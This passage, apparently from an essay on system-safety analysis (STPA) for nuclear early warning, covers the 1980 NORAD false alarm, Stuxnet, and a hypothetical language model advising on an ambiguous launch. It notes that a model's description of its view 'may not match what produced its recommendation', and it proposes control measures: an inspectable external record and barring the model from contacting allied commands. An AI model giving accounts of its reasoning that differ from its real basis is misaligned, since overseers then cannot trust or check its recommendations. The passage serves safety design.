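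The results also depend on an accurate diagram. To find the fault of June 1980, an analyst would have had to know that NORAD's line test used the same format as an attack warning. A diagram that showed only real warnings, or one that left out the aide who telephoned Brzezinski, would have hidden the danger. Secrecy keeps outsiders from checking for such gaps, as it does with a dependency map. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, warn that an analysis is "only valid inside the frame it draws", and that a more detailed frame makes people more likely to assume a system is safe because it passed the analysis.

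STPA handles sabotage fairly well, because a controller's false picture of the system is dangerous whether it comes from an accident or an attack. Leveson's example is Stuxnet, a computer worm that made the controllers of Iranian centrifuges register a speed below the true one, so they sped the machines up until they wore out. A rival government is harder to handle, because it is a controller with its own aims and no designer can impose a safety constraint on it.

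Designers usually deal with what they cannot control by assuming the worst. The worst case for mistaken use is a peaceful rival whose missile test looks like an attack, while for a failure to respond it is a rival whose attack looks like a test. A response that is safe in one case is dangerous in the other, so designers cannot plan for a single worst case.

Language models make it harder for the analyst to trace an unsafe action to a false picture of events. In ordinary fire control software, an engineer can find the line that marks a track as active, but a language model has no such line. Its picture of events depends on its context and a vast number of learned values. Hruby and Miller note that people can read the values in a neural network without being able to establish why it arrived at them. The model can describe its view of the situation, but that description is another output and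 may not match what produced its recommendation. Kroll and colleagues list as an open question whether STPA needs to change for systems that learn from examples instead of following written instructions.

Designers can partly avoid the problem by keeping the official picture outside the model. An ordinary program would fill in the launch-report form suggested earlier. The language model could read this form but not alter it, and the conference would see it beside the model's page. Officials could then check the model's claims against a picture that engineers can inspect, though this would not reveal why the model recommended dispersal.

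Each such safeguard is also another part that can fail, as Perrow's theory would suggest. Kroll and colleagues follow Leveson in replying that extra controls can help if engineers derive them from a model of the whole system and keep that model up to date. A redesign that removes the hazard is better still, because it reduces both danger and complexity. In the ambiguous-launch case, designers could stop the language model from contacting allied commands. The duty officer would then have to telephone them, which would use up some of the ten minutes, but a question from the software could no longer lead anyone to start the bombers' engines.
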